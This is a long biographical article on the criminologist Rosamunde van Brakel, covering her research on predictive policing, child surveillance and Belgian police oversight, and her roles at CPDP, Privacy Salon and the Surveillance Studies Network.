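# Rosamunde van Brakel: career and work of a surveillance scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel

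## Training, early posts and doctorate, 2004 to 2018

Rosamunde van Brakel is a criminologist and assistant professor at Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-language university in Brussels. She has studied surveillance technology in the public sector since 2006, especially its use by police. Her VUB profile lists expert evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2021 and an invitation to speak at the European Parliament's spyware inquiry in 2022.

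Her field, surveillance studies, examines how states, companies and individuals watch, record and sort people, and with what effects. It draws on sociology, criminology, geography and law, and has had its own journal, *Surveillance & Society*, since 2002. Sorting matters as much as watching because it affects how people are treated. For example, an airport system may score travellers and send the high scorers to a second check. This is usually called "social sorting", an idea most closely associated with the sociologist David Lyon.

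Pre-emptive surveillance means collecting and analysing information to intervene before an expected harm or crime occurs. Unlike an ordinary investigation, it starts before any offence has been committed, and often without a suspect.

Predictive policing means using data analysis to forecast crime and acting on the forecast. In *Legal, Ethical, and Social Issues of AI and Law Enforcement in Europe*, Van Brakel traces it to intelligence-led policing, a 1990s management approach that put data analysis at the centre of police decisions. Analysts later drew "prospective" hotspot maps, which use recorded crimes to estimate where the risk will lie next. A British tool called ProMap was one of the first applications. The spread of machine learning early this century led to what police now call predictive policing, which, like the earlier methods, assumes that crime is regular enough to calculate.

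### Studies and first posts

Van Brakel studied educational sciences and criminology at KU Leuven and the University of Ottawa, according to *Rosamunde Elise Van Brakel*, her entry in the Flemish research portal. M. Depaepe supervised her first master's thesis, a 2004 historical study of G. Stanley Hall, the American psychologist who helped to found the study of childhood and adolescence. It covered Hall's influence on the "pedagogisation" of talk about masturbation, meaning how the topic became one for educators.

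She wrote her second thesis, *Surveillance as Social Sorting: Passenger Profiling*, under F. Verbruggen in 2008. Passenger profiling uses data about travellers to decide who gets extra scrutiny. Her doctorate later combined the topics of the two theses, since it concerned children and the sorting of people by risk. She dates the start of her surveillance research to 2006, between the two theses.

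She also worked outside universities, as a policy assistant to the Flemish government's representative in the United Kingdom and as a researcher for the Belgian Ministry of Justice. At VUB she joined two projects, SIAM and CRISP, under the Seventh Framework Programme, the European Union's main research fund at the time. In SIAM she studied how security technologies in transport infringe on people's freedom, a subject close to that of her 2008 thesis. CRISP dealt with schemes for evaluating and certifying security products. In 2010 she won the *Surveillance & Society* best paper prize, which the university lists without the paper's title.

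### Policing before the crime

Her 2011 article with Paul De Hert first brought together the themes of her later work. De Hert is a professor at Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and a member of its Law, Science, Technology and Society research group (LSTS), to which van Brakel also belonged at the time. He had co-written a detailed analysis of intelligence-led policing in 2005 and would later supervise her doctorate. According to VUB, he is also linked to Privacy Salon, the non-profit organisation she helped found.

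The article appeared in the *Journal of Police Studies* as "Policing, surveillance and law in a pre-crime society". The term "pre-crime" comes from Philip K. Dick's science fiction, and Steven Spielberg's film *Minority Report* made it famous. Criminologists use it for a real shift towards acting before a crime happens. Lucia Zedner, quoted in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, describes the aim as forestalling something that "has not yet occurred and may never do so".

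De Pauw, Ponsaers, van der Vijver and colleagues (2011), in *Technological Led Policing*, the journal issue that carried the article, set out its argument in their editorial. It runs roughly like this:

- Police are using far more surveillance technology, and both they and policy makers increasingly believe that it lets them predict crime, at least to some extent. Van Brakel and De Hert call the resulting model "pre-emptive policing".
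- The trend has a social history. For this they turn to David Garland's theory of the "culture of control".
- Pre-emptive policing has important consequences that nobody intended. To find them, the two authors read across policing research, surveillance studies, and science and technology studies.
- The law has to deal with these consequences too. Van Brakel and De Hert examine critically how European law does so, by discussing several judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

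They conclude that proportionality, transparency, non-discrimination and due process should be central when police develop new models of working.

The editors' sketch of the new culture of crime control helps explain Garland. In their account, people used to see crime as a product of deprivation, which social policy might cure. Governments then became less ambitious and tried to reduce opportunities for crime and manage its risks. A technology that is supposed to measure risk in advance is very attractive to a government trying to manage it.

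Prediction makes the four principles harder to uphold. Proportionality means weighing an intrusion against the harm it prevents, and here the harm is hypothetical. Due process lets a person contest an accusation, but nobody can prove that they were never going to commit a burglary. If the forecast draws on records of past police attention, it may also perpetuate old discrimination, and without transparency no outsider could tell.

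Van Brakel and De Hert did not set out to present new data, so their article can show that certain consequences are plausible and that the law should be ready for them, but not how often they occur. Few people knew more in 2011, when Jim Byrne and Gary Marx reviewed the American research for the same journal issue and found that remarkably little was known about the intended and unintended effects of police technology.

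Other contributors were more worried about police falling behind. Rutger Rienks and Jacques Tuin, both advisers at the Dutch national police agency, argued that a force that can no longer make society safer loses its legitimacy, and that criminals were already profiting from new technology. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research institute, described sensor networks that could track people and automatically detect deviant behaviour. Rienks and Tuin's point about legitimacy is compatible with van Brakel and De Hert's position. The two sides differ mostly on whether safeguards must be in place when police decide to deploy a system or can be added once it works.

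### The Dutch council and big data

From 2014 to 2015 van Brakel worked on secondment at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions. The government had asked the WRR for advice on big data, privacy and security on 26 May 2014. According to the WRR's *Big Data, privacy and security*, the government asked whether the law could distinguish more clearly between access to data, its collection and its use, and whether profiling could become transparent without losing its value for security. It also asked what quantum computers would mean for encryption, and how citizens could influence the way the state manages data.

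Ernst Hirsch Ballin, a member of the council, chaired the project team, and Dennis Broeders coordinated it. Hirsch Ballin handed the report to the Dutch minister of security and justice on 28 April 2016 (WRR, 2016). On the same day the council published a companion volume, *Exploring the Boundaries of Big Data* (van der Sloot, Broeders and Schrijvers, 2016). It includes one chapter by van Brakel and another by De Hert and Hans Lammerant.

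Scholars had written a great deal about how big data empowers or disempowers people in advertising, medicine and other areas, but much less about its effects on citizens in policing. In her chapter *Pre-Emptive Big Data Surveillance and its (Dis)Empowering Consequences*, van Brakel (2016) set out to fill this gap. She needed a clearer idea of what predictive policing is, so she divided it into two types.

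*Predictive mapping* forecasts where and when crime is likely. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS), for example, divides a map of the Netherlands into squares of 125 by 125 metres and shows which squares have the highest chance of crime, and when (Rienks and Schuilenburg, 2020). Most European mapping systems have forecast burglary, and police adjust their patrols to the forecast.

*Predictive identification* forecasts who is likely to offend or become a victim. In Europe it has mainly been used to estimate whether a known offender will reoffend, but van Brakel also includes passenger profiling, her 2008 topic, in this category.

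The distinction is useful because the errors have different effects. A wrong map sends a patrol car to a quiet street, while a wrong identification puts suspicion on a particular person, who may never learn of it. The distinction can blur, though, because a CAS square covers about one and a half hectares. In a dense city that can be a few apartment blocks, whose residents will meet more police whether or not anyone has named them. If the extra patrols also record extra offences, the next forecast rises and the police return to the same neighbourhood, whatever its true crime rate.

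Van Brakel put brackets in the "(dis)empowerment" of her title because she set out to discuss effects in both directions. The Dutch cabinet's reply to the council, a letter of 11 November 2016 from the minister of security and justice (Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie, 2016), contains a good example of a positive effect. Police might warn residents that the risk of burglary in their area has gone up, so that they can lock their windows or keep an eye on a neighbour's house. If the same forecast goes only to a patrol, the residents cannot act on it, and some of them may be stopped in the street because of it.

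Much therefore depends on who receives the prediction and what they may do with it. The WRR's English policy brief, *Big Data and Security Policies* (Broeders, Schrijvers and Hirsch Ballin, 2017), similarly separates "consequential" predictions, which help people choose well, from "pre-emptive" ones, which restrict their options. It found that security agencies mostly used big data pre-emptively and rarely to equip people against risks.

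Van Brakel later criticised these technologies more strongly. In her 2021 chapter *Rethinking predictive policing*, she wrote that research increasingly showed them working "to disempower communities" and adding to discrimination and segregation. She was criticising predictive policing "deployed in a repressive way", and she proposed a more inclusive and democratic form of it.

Strikwerda's *Predictive policing* discusses two Dutch tools, CAS and the welfare-fraud system SyRI, against much the same background of the pre-crime society and the culture of control. Strikwerda also sets out the risks, but recommends that police use the predictions more widely, to direct problem-oriented responses to the right persons and places as well as to deploy officers. For places, this is quite close to van Brakel's position, since fixing a burglary-prone street helps its residents. The recommendation is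 harder to accept for persons, because it depends on the tool picking out the right ones, which is in doubt.

### From collecting data to using it

*Big Data and security policies* (Broeders, Schrijvers and colleagues, 2017), an article in *Computer Law and Security Review*, brought the council's main proposal to an international audience. Van Brakel is the fourth of its six authors, so the argument is the team's rather than hers alone.

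It begins with the idea that citizens are free partly because the state keeps its distance from their private lives and judges them on what they do, not who they are. Big data reduces that distance, most unfairly when officials act on a statistical probability to which the individual may be an exception. The law of the time mainly governed how agencies collected and shared data. The team thought the biggest opportunities and risks came later, in analysis and use, and wanted new rules for those stages.

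The policy brief shows why with the case of iCOV, a Dutch anti-fraud agency that pools data from the police, prosecutors, the tax authority and others. When a member agency already suspects someone, iCOV reports on that person's assets and financial network. By 2016 it had enough expertise to consider building profiles and searching the whole database for possible fraudsters, without collecting any new records. A rule about collection would not cover this change, even though it would greatly affect the people in the database.

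For the analysis phase, the team proposed a duty of care, with internal audits and external reviews, and a sunset clause that would end projects unless they were renewed. For the use phase, they wanted tighter rules for profiles and for decisions that software makes or helps to make, and a law making the agency that processes the data responsible for the accuracy of its analysis. Supervisors would get more technical expertise, access and money, and citizens would have more opportunity to go to court.

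The cabinet agreed with the main proposal. The minister wrote that stricter conditions on data collection would block much of the promise of big data from the start. But the cabinet understood "regulation" as a mix of statute and policy principles, which is weaker than the legislation the team wanted on some points. It also thought that complete openness about risk criteria and algorithms could help the fraudsters and criminals they were meant to catch, and left open how much transparency was possible.

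The minister's letter contains a deeper worry about the whole approach. Both the WRR and the Privacycoalitie, an alliance of Dutch organisations, companies and individuals, had pointed out that big data by definition involves gathering huge amounts of information, which puts pressure on the legal principles of necessity and proportionality. Rules on use do not remove that pressure. Someone who stops visiting certain websites for fear of being profiled has already lost something, even if no official ever opens the file. The council did want to keep the existing rules on collection, but the team's proposals do little to settle whether those rules were strong enough.

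### The doctorate

Van Brakel defended her doctorate in criminology, on the pre-emptive surveillance of children, at VUB in April 2018. De Hert supervised it with Kristel Beyens of the university's Crime and Society research group (CRiS), according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Rosamunde van Brakel*.

The title of her doctoral thesis varies between sources. Her current university profile has *Taming the future: A rhizomatic analysis of preemptive surveillance of children*. The page that names her supervisors has a question mark after "future" and "the Unintended Consequences" of such surveillance as the object of the analysis. re:publica's speaker biography, *Rosamunde van Brakel*, which dates from before she had finished, adds "and its consequences" at the end. The version with "Unintended Consequences" has the clearest link to her work with De Hert in 2011, when they were already looking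 for the unintended consequences of pre-emptive policing.

The term "rhizomatic" comes from botany, where a rhizome is a stem that grows horizontally underground, as in ginger, and can send up a shoot at almost any point. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari made it a model of thought in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) and contrasted it with the tree. A tree has one root, and explaining a branch means tracing it back to that root. A rhizome has no centre or proper starting point. Any part of it may connect to any other, and if it is cut, the pieces keep growing.

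A tree-like study of child surveillance would pick one programme, find the law or ministry behind it, and trace the effects from there. A rhizomatic study can start anywhere, such as with a teacher's note or a field in a police database, and follow the connections through schools, youth care, software and theories of delinquency. This suits a search for side effects, which tend to turn up where nobody was responsible for looking. However, the method has no natural stopping point and no built-in way to tell a major cause from a minor one. Van Brakel has still kept the idea. She and Lander Govaerts developed the notion of rhizomatic harm in *Exploring the impact of algorithmic policing on social justice* (2024), which has "rhizome" and "assemblage" among its keywords.

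The thesis seems to remain unpublished, judging by her own later citation of it, so other scholars have had little chance to test its findings in print. Her later chapter on AI and law enforcement draws on it to argue that risk profiles, which used to come from scientific research, now often come from patterns that software finds in data, and that automation does not fix the old weaknesses of risk assessment. Critics doubted the research on "risk factors" behind the theories of crime that these assessments apply long before computers did the scoring, and those doubts remain when an algorithm uses the same factors. A profile drawn purely from data avoids that problem, but there may then be no theory to explain why a child with these traits should be a risk.

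The stakes are high for children because the forecast reaches far ahead and the outcome is usually rare. If 100 out of 10,000 children will go on to commit a serious offence, a tool that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the rest will flag 1,080 children. Of those, 990, or about 92 percent, would never have committed such an offence. Real systems can do worse. Van Brakel cites Christopher Church and Amanda Fairchild's assessment of a predictive model used by children's services in Los Angeles. Its promoters had called it highly effective, but it gave a false alarm 96 percent of the time.

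## Running a conference, a scholarly network and a research chair, 2013 to 2023

Van Brakel helped run Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), a large annual conference in Brussels, for at least four years before she defended her doctorate in 2018. Academics, lawyers, policy makers, companies and campaigners go there to discuss how governments and businesses use personal data.

### CPDP and Privacy Salon

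According to CPDP, research groups from VUB, the University of Namur and Tilburg University founded it in 2007 as a non-profit platform. VUB's group was LSTS, where De Hert and Serge Gutwirth worked. The same three groups organised a conference in 2007 with deBuren, a Flemish-Dutch house of debate, and both men sat on its scientific committee (FIDIS, *Reinventing Data-Protection?*, 2007). A French and a German research institute joined CPDP later, and 20 academic centres now support it.

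De Hert has been CPDP's central figure throughout. According to his biography at HPNLU, an Indian law university, he founded the conference, which holds 90 panels a year. He was still one of its two directors in 2025, according to CPDP's *Organisation 2025*. CPDP is certainly large for a conference on privacy. De Hert's own university, VUB, calls it the world's largest conference on digital security in *Thinking must never submit itself*, but that is hard to believe, since industry events such as the RSA Conference in San Francisco draw tens of thousands of people.

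Universities, public bodies, companies and research projects can organise panels. They pay a fee for each panel, which offsets their speakers' free entry. A programme committee makes the final decisions and checks each panel for originality, gender balance and a mix of disciplines and countries. CPDP pays no speaker fees, but it covers travel for doctoral students and for speakers who cannot afford the trip, such as people from campaign groups.

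Sources differ on when van Brakel started. *Rosamunde Elise Van Brakel*, the research portal entry, lists her as managing director from 2013 to 2021, while her current profile at Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists her as event director from 2014 to 2021. Both may be right, because the conference took place in January in those years and preparations for the 2014 edition would have begun in 2013. In his welcome to participants in the programme of CPDP (2014), De Hert mentioned Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency contractor who had just leaked documents about mass surveillance, and the reform that became the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union was then negotiating.

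In 2014 van Brakel, De Hert and Ulrich Seldeslachts founded Privacy Salon, a non-profit organisation that informs the public, policy makers and industry about privacy and the social effects of new technology. It also puts on exhibitions and other cultural events. LSTS considers it a spin-off, but it also had a link to industry from the start through the network of LSEC, a European association of security professionals, researchers and companies with which Seldeslachts was connected. Van Brakel was Privacy Salon's executive director from 4 November 2014 to 28 February 2022, and later sat on its board.

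Van Brakel was executive director of Privacy Salon, which also handles CPDP's finances, including money from sponsors.

### The dispute over sponsors

CPDP invited Aral Balkan, a designer and privacy campaigner, to join Shoshana Zuboff on a panel about surveillance capitalism, her term for business models that profit from recording and predicting what people do. Balkan withdrew after seeing that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces and intelligence agencies, was sponsoring the conference. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were also sponsors. He explained his reasons in *Why I’m not speaking at CPDP*, an undated post on his website, ar.al, which seems to concern the January 2016 conference.

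Balkan was happy to debate these companies but objected to their sponsorship, because a sponsor has "paid for the table" and gains a reputation for caring about privacy. He thought a privacy conference should refuse money from any company whose core business is to sell personal data or profit from the loss of privacy. He also doubted that sponsors had no influence on the programme. A Facebook employee was due to chair a session presenting the results of a project that Facebook had commissioned, and Microsoft employees were chairing two other sessions.

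The other panellists acknowledged the problem, and some urged Balkan to take part under protest. De Hert replied by email for the organisers. Balkan did not publish the reply, but claimed it meant that they would accept money from anybody.

This hostile paraphrase does not match CPDP's written funding policy. The organisers may refuse sponsors whose main activities are incompatible with the aims of the conference, or whose presence would keep others away. No single sponsor may cover more than 7.5 percent of the total cost, and private companies together may not cover more than 49 percent. The committee adds its own chair or moderator to panels by anyone other than CPDP's academic partners. CPDP also promised to publish the names of sponsored speakers and their sponsors from 2016, so it probably wrote at least part of the policy around the time of the dispute.

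The most expensive sponsorship package costs 30,000 euros, so under the 7.5 percent rule the conference must cost at least 400,000 euros. A single company paying that share could not easily dictate the programme, but six sponsors at the limit could together cover 45 percent of the cost, and organisers who depend on companies for nearly half their budget may hesitate to offend them as a group. The rules also do little about Balkan's main complaint, because a logo can improve a company's reputation even if the company has no influence on the programme and the conference publishes its name as a sponsor.

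De Hert set out the organisers' general case ten years later, in a statement from CPDP (2025) about a different controversy, which concerned a pool of speakers from sponsoring organisations. He described CPDP as a conference for all sides, neither a trade fair nor an activist forum, and called scrutiny of its sponsors legitimate and necessary. He said the organisers had ended sponsorships when "reference groups" raised concerns, but he did not name the sponsors.

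The Amsterdam Privacy Conference had the same problem as CPDP. In September 2018 ten Oever (2018) circulated a statement against Palantir's sponsorship of the event, arguing that it drove away scholars who would otherwise have taken part. According to the statement, some other conferences had already dropped the company.

Balkan's post does not mention van Brakel, so it is not evidence of her view, but the dispute is relevant to her because she studies police use of such software. Her writing shows no sign that the sponsors made her more cautious. Her criticism of predictive policing became sharper between 2016 and 2021, while she was running the conference.

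### The research chair

Van Brakel took on a second organising role on 1 October 2019, as coordinator of the new VUB Chair in Surveillance Studies, and held it until 2023. The Faculty of Law and Criminology had set up the temporary chair at LSTS, with support from CRiS and from SMIT, a VUB group that studies media and technology. According to LSTS's *New Chair Surveillance Studies* (2019), the chair was meant to encourage research across disciplines, connect Belgian researchers with each other and colleagues abroad, and build a centre of knowledge on surveillance in Belgium. The founders also wanted to find out whether VUB could have a permanent research group on surveillance across its faculties.

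VUB describes its chairs as partnerships in which a company, a social organisation or a private donor funds a professor's research or teaching. The outside partner for this chair was Privacy Salon, which van Brakel herself directed, so the money probably came from or through that organisation.

Gutwirth chaired the steering committee. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the other members were De Hert, Seldeslachts, Kristel Beyens of CRiS and Jo Pierson of SMIT. Van Brakel already knew three of them well, as her doctoral supervisors or as co-founders of Privacy Salon. This must have made the chair easier to set up, but a committee of close colleagues was less likely to scrutinize it independently.

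The research chair's most visible product was a series of 18 seminars. Peter Fussey, a criminologist at the University of Essex, gave the first in November 2019, on his observation of London police trials of live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The rest were online, which made it easier to invite speakers from other continents. *Upcoming Seminars*, from the VUB Chair in Surveillance Studies, lists talks by Shivangi Narayan on facial recognition by police in India, Elizabeth Joh on AI and policing in the United States, and Sarah Brayne on data and police discretion.

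About a third of the seminars were about the police. Others covered schools, workplaces, welfare, border control and the surveillance of exiled dissidents, so the programme was much broader than van Brakel's own research. Some seminars led to writing by the chair's researchers, such as a blog post by doctoral researcher Lander Govaerts on facial recognition in Delhi.

Govaerts and Bram Visser were the two doctoral researchers most involved in the chair's work on police. Visser, who had studied political science and law, was writing about the democratic governance of surveillance technology in Belgium. He also coordinated panels and handled publicity for CPDP, according to *Bram Visser* (VUB Chair in Surveillance Studies). In 2023 he published an article on whether more police cameras in the Brussels region were necessary and proportionate.

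Govaerts is a sociologist who in October 2021 joined a project on human rights and accountability that van Brakel co-led. He had already used Deleuze and Guattari in a thesis on the occupation of urban space, according to CRiS's *Lander Govaerts*. This helps to explain why he and van Brakel later built their joint article around the rhizome.

### The 2022 workshop on police oversight

In January 2021 the chair hosted a CPDP panel, listed in Northumbria University's *Invited Panel speaker*, on whether the people in police databases should help oversee surveillance technology. People from the public sector, universities and civil society in Britain and Belgium also discussed oversight at a closed workshop on 4 and 5 October 2022.

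Visser moderated the first day, which covered how police decide to use a surveillance technology and how they weigh crime control and performance against privacy and social harm. Govaerts moderated the second, on accountability when a private company makes the technology. If a police force buys facial recognition software, for example, its officers may not know how the program ranks possible matches. The body overseeing the police needs answers from the company, over which it may have no authority.

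Visser and Govaerts wrote up the discussion in a 12-page report, the VUB Chair in Surveillance Studies' *Workshop Report* (2023). It starts from the premise that body cameras, drones, number-plate readers, predictive systems and similar tools all have both intended and unintended consequences, which strain the usual forms of oversight. Van Brakel and De Hert had the same concern in 2011. By 2022 the question had become more practical, because police were already using many of the tools and oversight bodies had to deal with them.

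The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. LSTS's *The VUB Chair in Surveillance Studies publishes workshop report on oversight* adds that the text is the organisers' interpretation and not the official position of any participant. Officials can speak more freely on these terms, but readers cannot tell whether a given view came from a police officer, a regulator or a campaigner. The report is therefore more useful for identifying problems than for judging how common they are.

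### The Surveillance Studies Network

The Surveillance Studies Network is a British charity for surveillance scholars. It owns and publishes *Surveillance & Society* and acts as a clearing house for research and consultancy. David Lyon, a sociologist known for his work on social sorting, was a director from 2006. Its trustees are unpaid. In the year to April 2025 it received £162,143 and spent £100,942, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity overview SURVEILLANCE STUDIES NETWORK*.

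Van Brakel became a director of the Surveillance Studies Network on 27 January 2019, the day Fussey resigned from its board, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for SURVEILLANCE STUDIES NETWORK (05794137)*. Ten months later, Fussey was the first speaker in her seminar series. She remained co-director until the end of 2023.

During her term she chaired the organising committee for the network's 2022 conference, held in Rotterdam from 1 to 3 June. Erasmus University Rotterdam lists ten committee members, from universities in Europe, North America and Nigeria and from one research company. Two Rotterdam academics, Jason Pridmore and Daniel Trottier, directed the conference locally. Van Brakel and Visser presented a paper there on whether Belgium's rules make police use of surveillance technology legitimate.

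Van Brakel is no longer a trustee of the Surveillance Studies Network, but she is still on its network and editorial board as conferences coordinator. The network now has a stricter policy on partners than CPDP has on sponsors. It refuses to work with academic institutions that United Nations bodies have identified as complicit in violations of international law, or with institutions that support oppressive regimes. Such a policy is easier for a small charity of scholars to adopt than for a conference that wants governments and companies to attend.

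### Academic posts

Van Brakel was based at LSTS for most of this period, as a research professor after her doctorate and later as an assistant professor and postdoctoral researcher. From 1 August 2021 to 31 July 2022 she was also associate professor of cybercrime and surveillance at Tilburg University, one of the three universities behind CPDP. For the first seven months of that appointment she still ran Privacy Salon, while also coordinating the chair and co-directing the network.

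After leaving CPDP's management, she returned as a speaker. In May 2023 she discussed surveillance harms and democratic oversight on a panel about emergency measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. She had just been a visiting professor at the University of Essex's Centre for Criminology, from 24 April to 19 May, where her programme included a seminar on the harms of algorithmic policing.

In mid-2023 she visited the University of Ottawa, where she had studied, for research. According to the VUB Chair in Surveillance Studies, she went to work with Valerie Steeves on risk assessment and "situation tables". These are regular meetings, common in Canada, at which police, health services and social agencies discuss people they believe to be at high risk and agree on how to intervene. Her doctorate also dealt with agencies acting on forecasts about particular people, but at situation tables they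 make these forecasts through discussion, not necessarily with software.

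## Research and public evidence on police oversight, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, van Brakel's research shifted from the effects of police technology to the bodies that check how police use it. She also advised on Belgium's coronavirus app and gave evidence to two parliaments.

### The argument of "How to Watch the Watchers?"

In *How to Watch the Watchers?* (2021), Van Brakel asked whether Belgian oversight deals with the social and ethical risks of algorithmic police surveillance, and concluded that it mostly does not. Two anonymous reviewers assessed the article before it appeared in *Surveillance & Society*, which belongs to the network she then co-directed. The article is theoretical and relies on laws, official documents and press reports.

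She begins with a 2004 definition by Lucas Introna and David Murakami Wood, who called surveillance algorithmic when a computer system provides "more than the raw data observed". Van Brakel updates it for machine learning, covering systems that range from those that classify, store, search and match data to those that find patterns in very large data sets and use them to predict events. The definition includes predictive policing and cameras that read number plates and look them up, but not cameras that only record. Another of her examples is the Briefcam software that police in and around Kortrijk have used since 2019. It sorts everything in a video into categories such as people, vehicles and animals, and can also recognise faces.

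One of the two oversight bodies, the Supervisory Body for Police Information (COC), began in 2015 as part of the Belgian Privacy Commission to supervise the national police database. It later became the independent data protection authority for the police. It advises police and policy makers, handles complaints and can start its own investigations. If a force breaks the rules, the COC can warn it, suspend a flow of data, or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. Van Brakel puts its staff at nine, although the posts she lists add up to ten. Two magistrates and a data protection expert run it. It also has three investigators, two of whom should come from the police, and a secretariat of four, including one ICT expert.

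The other body, Comité P, is the general police watchdog, established by a 1991 law. It handles complaints, carries out criminal investigations and studies wider problems in policing. Its members need seven years' experience in fields such as criminal law, criminology or management, but the law does not require technical knowledge. Official budget documents from 2019 recorded a serious staff shortage at both bodies. Van Brakel concludes that Comité P cannot play a significant role in this area, which leaves most of the work to the small COC.

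Some evidence goes against her picture of weak oversight. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The guard dogs of our criminal justice system* describes a comparison of Belgium and the Netherlands, based on 43 interviews with senior police officers, magistrates and directors of oversight bodies. The researchers found much more capacity for oversight in Belgium. But they studied oversight of the police and justice system in general, so Belgium may well have many overseers but very few who can examine an algorithm.

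Van Brakel's main objection would remain even if the COC had plenty of staff. She calls Belgian oversight "judicial", meaning that it checks whether police comply with the law, mostly data protection law. That law covers only personal data. According to van Brakel, the COC therefore does not investigate predictive policing, which often uses aggregated data. Her argument is more plausible for predictive mapping than for predictive identification, and even a map may start from crime records that name people.

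Compliance checks also miss what she calls *socio-technical harms*, which existing social structures and technology cause together. She gives the example of Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested two Black men after facial recognition software produced false matches. Neither man looked like the suspect, and the officers had a picture to compare them with. One lost his job and his car. Better software might have prevented the false matches, but careful officers could also have prevented the arrests, so auditing only the software would miss part of the problem.

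Her four conclusions are:

1. Algorithmic police surveillance challenges traditional oversight.
2. Judicial oversight is not enough to deal with the wide range of socio-technical harms.
3. Oversight in Belgium is not independent, and members of the public have no part in it.
4. Oversight takes place after the fact, when the harm may already have happened.

Van Brakel wants someone to ask whether a technology is in the public interest before police invest in it. She also wants minimum scientific standards, regular independent evaluations, and a role for civil society and the people under surveillance. This early check matters because the COC and Comité P can investigate on their own initiative, but do so only after police have spent the money. Forces often carry out data protection impact assessments, which study the risks to people's rights, after that point too.

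Van Brakel supports public involvement by citing a clause in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that requires organisations to seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". The clause is weaker support than it looks, because a separate EU directive without such a clause applies when police process data to prevent or investigate crime. She also does not specify who would choose the public's representatives or whether they could block a purchase, details that would determine how much power they had.

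### The airport and the Jewish Quarter

Two Belgian cases show how the COC's legal test works. In early 2017 the federal police began testing facial recognition on four cameras at Brussels airport. The system turned the faces of passers-by into biometric templates, stored snapshots, and compared them with lists of suspects. It produced so many false matches that the police stopped the test in March.

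The COC later visited the airport and found the system still partly active. The system no longer compared anyone with a list, but it was still taking and storing snapshots of all passengers. According to van Brakel, the COC held that the police had created an illegal database because they had not done an impact assessment or told the COC about the pilot. The COC imposed a temporary ban.

The legal test stopped the police from collecting images of people who were not suspected of anything. But it did so late, and on grounds that better paperwork and a firmer legal basis might remove. The police then set up a working group on biometric data. The home affairs minister at the time said lawyers were looking at which laws would have to change to allow such processing, because it could make the security services more efficient. The same cameras could pass the test if parliament changes the law.

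In 2013 police installed high-quality cameras in Antwerp's Jewish Quarter to protect residents from terrorism. In March 2021 a Flemish newspaper reported that police were using them to check compliance with COVID-19 rules. Van Brakel, Kudina and colleagues (2022) add in *Bridging values* that this included counting how many people entered synagogues.

In van Brakel's account, the COC found the new use lawful because the cameras' official purpose allowed police to use them for all their administrative and judicial tasks. She calls this a classic example of "function creep", in which a technology introduced for one purpose gradually acquires others. She also asks whether the practice discriminated against a religious group. People who had accepted cameras as protection were now watched more closely than other residents because of where they lived and prayed.

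A body that can ban police systems should apply rules that police can know in advance, and three directors with no electoral mandate are not obviously the right people to make broader ethical judgments. Van Brakel herself cites the political scientist Charles Raab, who observes that the laws governing data protection authorities rarely let them consider a wide range of values. This suggests that the fault lies more with the COC's mandate than with the COC. But proportionality and non-discrimination are also legal principles, as van Brakel and De Hert stressed in 2011, so a stricter reading of the existing law might have been enough to question the Antwerp cameras.

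She also suggests that the COC's lack of independence may have affected the outcome. The article gives no evidence of this, and the cameras' broad legal purpose is enough to explain the decision. The COC had also been willing to stop a federal police project at the airport.

### The Coronalert app

Van Brakel had already tried something like her remedy on Coronalert, Belgium's contact-tracing app. From mid-May 2020 she belonged to a working group that advised the federal and regional governments on the app. LSTS (2020) lists seven members, including the cryptographer Bart Preneel, who led the group, and experts from universities and companies.

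In an interview with VUB (2020), she said she had advised the group and organised a public consultation on the app's privacy statement and its technical and social aspects, because the group wanted to develop the app democratically. She described the app as privacy-friendly because it used Bluetooth to register nearby phones, did not save locations, and kept its data on the phone instead of in a government database. The app depended on a system from Apple and Google. She believed Apple's privacy promises but was more doubtful about Google, which has a different business model. She said an independent commission would check the app.

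Van Brakel and colleagues write that the working group proposed an independent, multidisciplinary oversight committee with members from civil society. On 13 October 2020, two weeks after the launch, the Belgian governments instead signed an agreement that gave oversight to an official committee on testing and tracing. The agreement left out civil society and made an interdisciplinary group of experts optional. Six months after the launch, nobody had formed that group.

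The consultation received only 23 submissions, so it could improve the design but could hardly represent Belgian public opinion. The app was carefully designed, but it was not effective. About 28 percent of smartphone users downloaded it, and only 37 percent of users who tested positive sent out a warning. If users and non-users mixed at random, both people would have had the app in about 8 percent of contacts between smartphone owners. Because so few users sent warnings, the app would have covered only about 3 percent of such contacts. Van Brakel and her co-authors suggest that uptake was low partly because there was no budget for a publicity campaign. The government planned a security audit but did not plan to evaluate whether the app worked.

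### Evidence to the House of Lords

The lack of evaluation was also her main theme when she spoke by video link to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee on 7 September 2021. The other witnesses were Elizabeth Joh, an American law professor, and Colin Gavaghan, a law professor who chaired an expert panel on new technology for the New Zealand police. The committee published the transcript as *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021).

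Van Brakel said that nobody had systematically evaluated smart cameras or predictive policing in Belgium, so it was impossible to tell whether they worked or were proportionate. Few details were public even about the predictive software that a coastal police force had been testing since 2016. Statewatch and two Belgian human rights groups later spent two years investigating such projects, according to Statewatch's *New report calls for a ban on predictive policing technologies*. The only benefit van Brakel named came from Focus, an app that lets Antwerp officers consult several databases in the street. Her evidence for it was an IT award and the enthusiasm of the police, a lower standard than she applied to camera systems.

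She described police procurement in Belgium as completely unclear, with no public information on the rules or on how forces made decisions. Buyers also need enough expertise to judge what a company promises. Joh's evidence suggests that a review tied to purchases would come too late for free trials. An American manufacturer had offered police forces a year of free body cameras but required them to use its software and store the footage on its servers. Reviews would therefore have to cover pilots as well.

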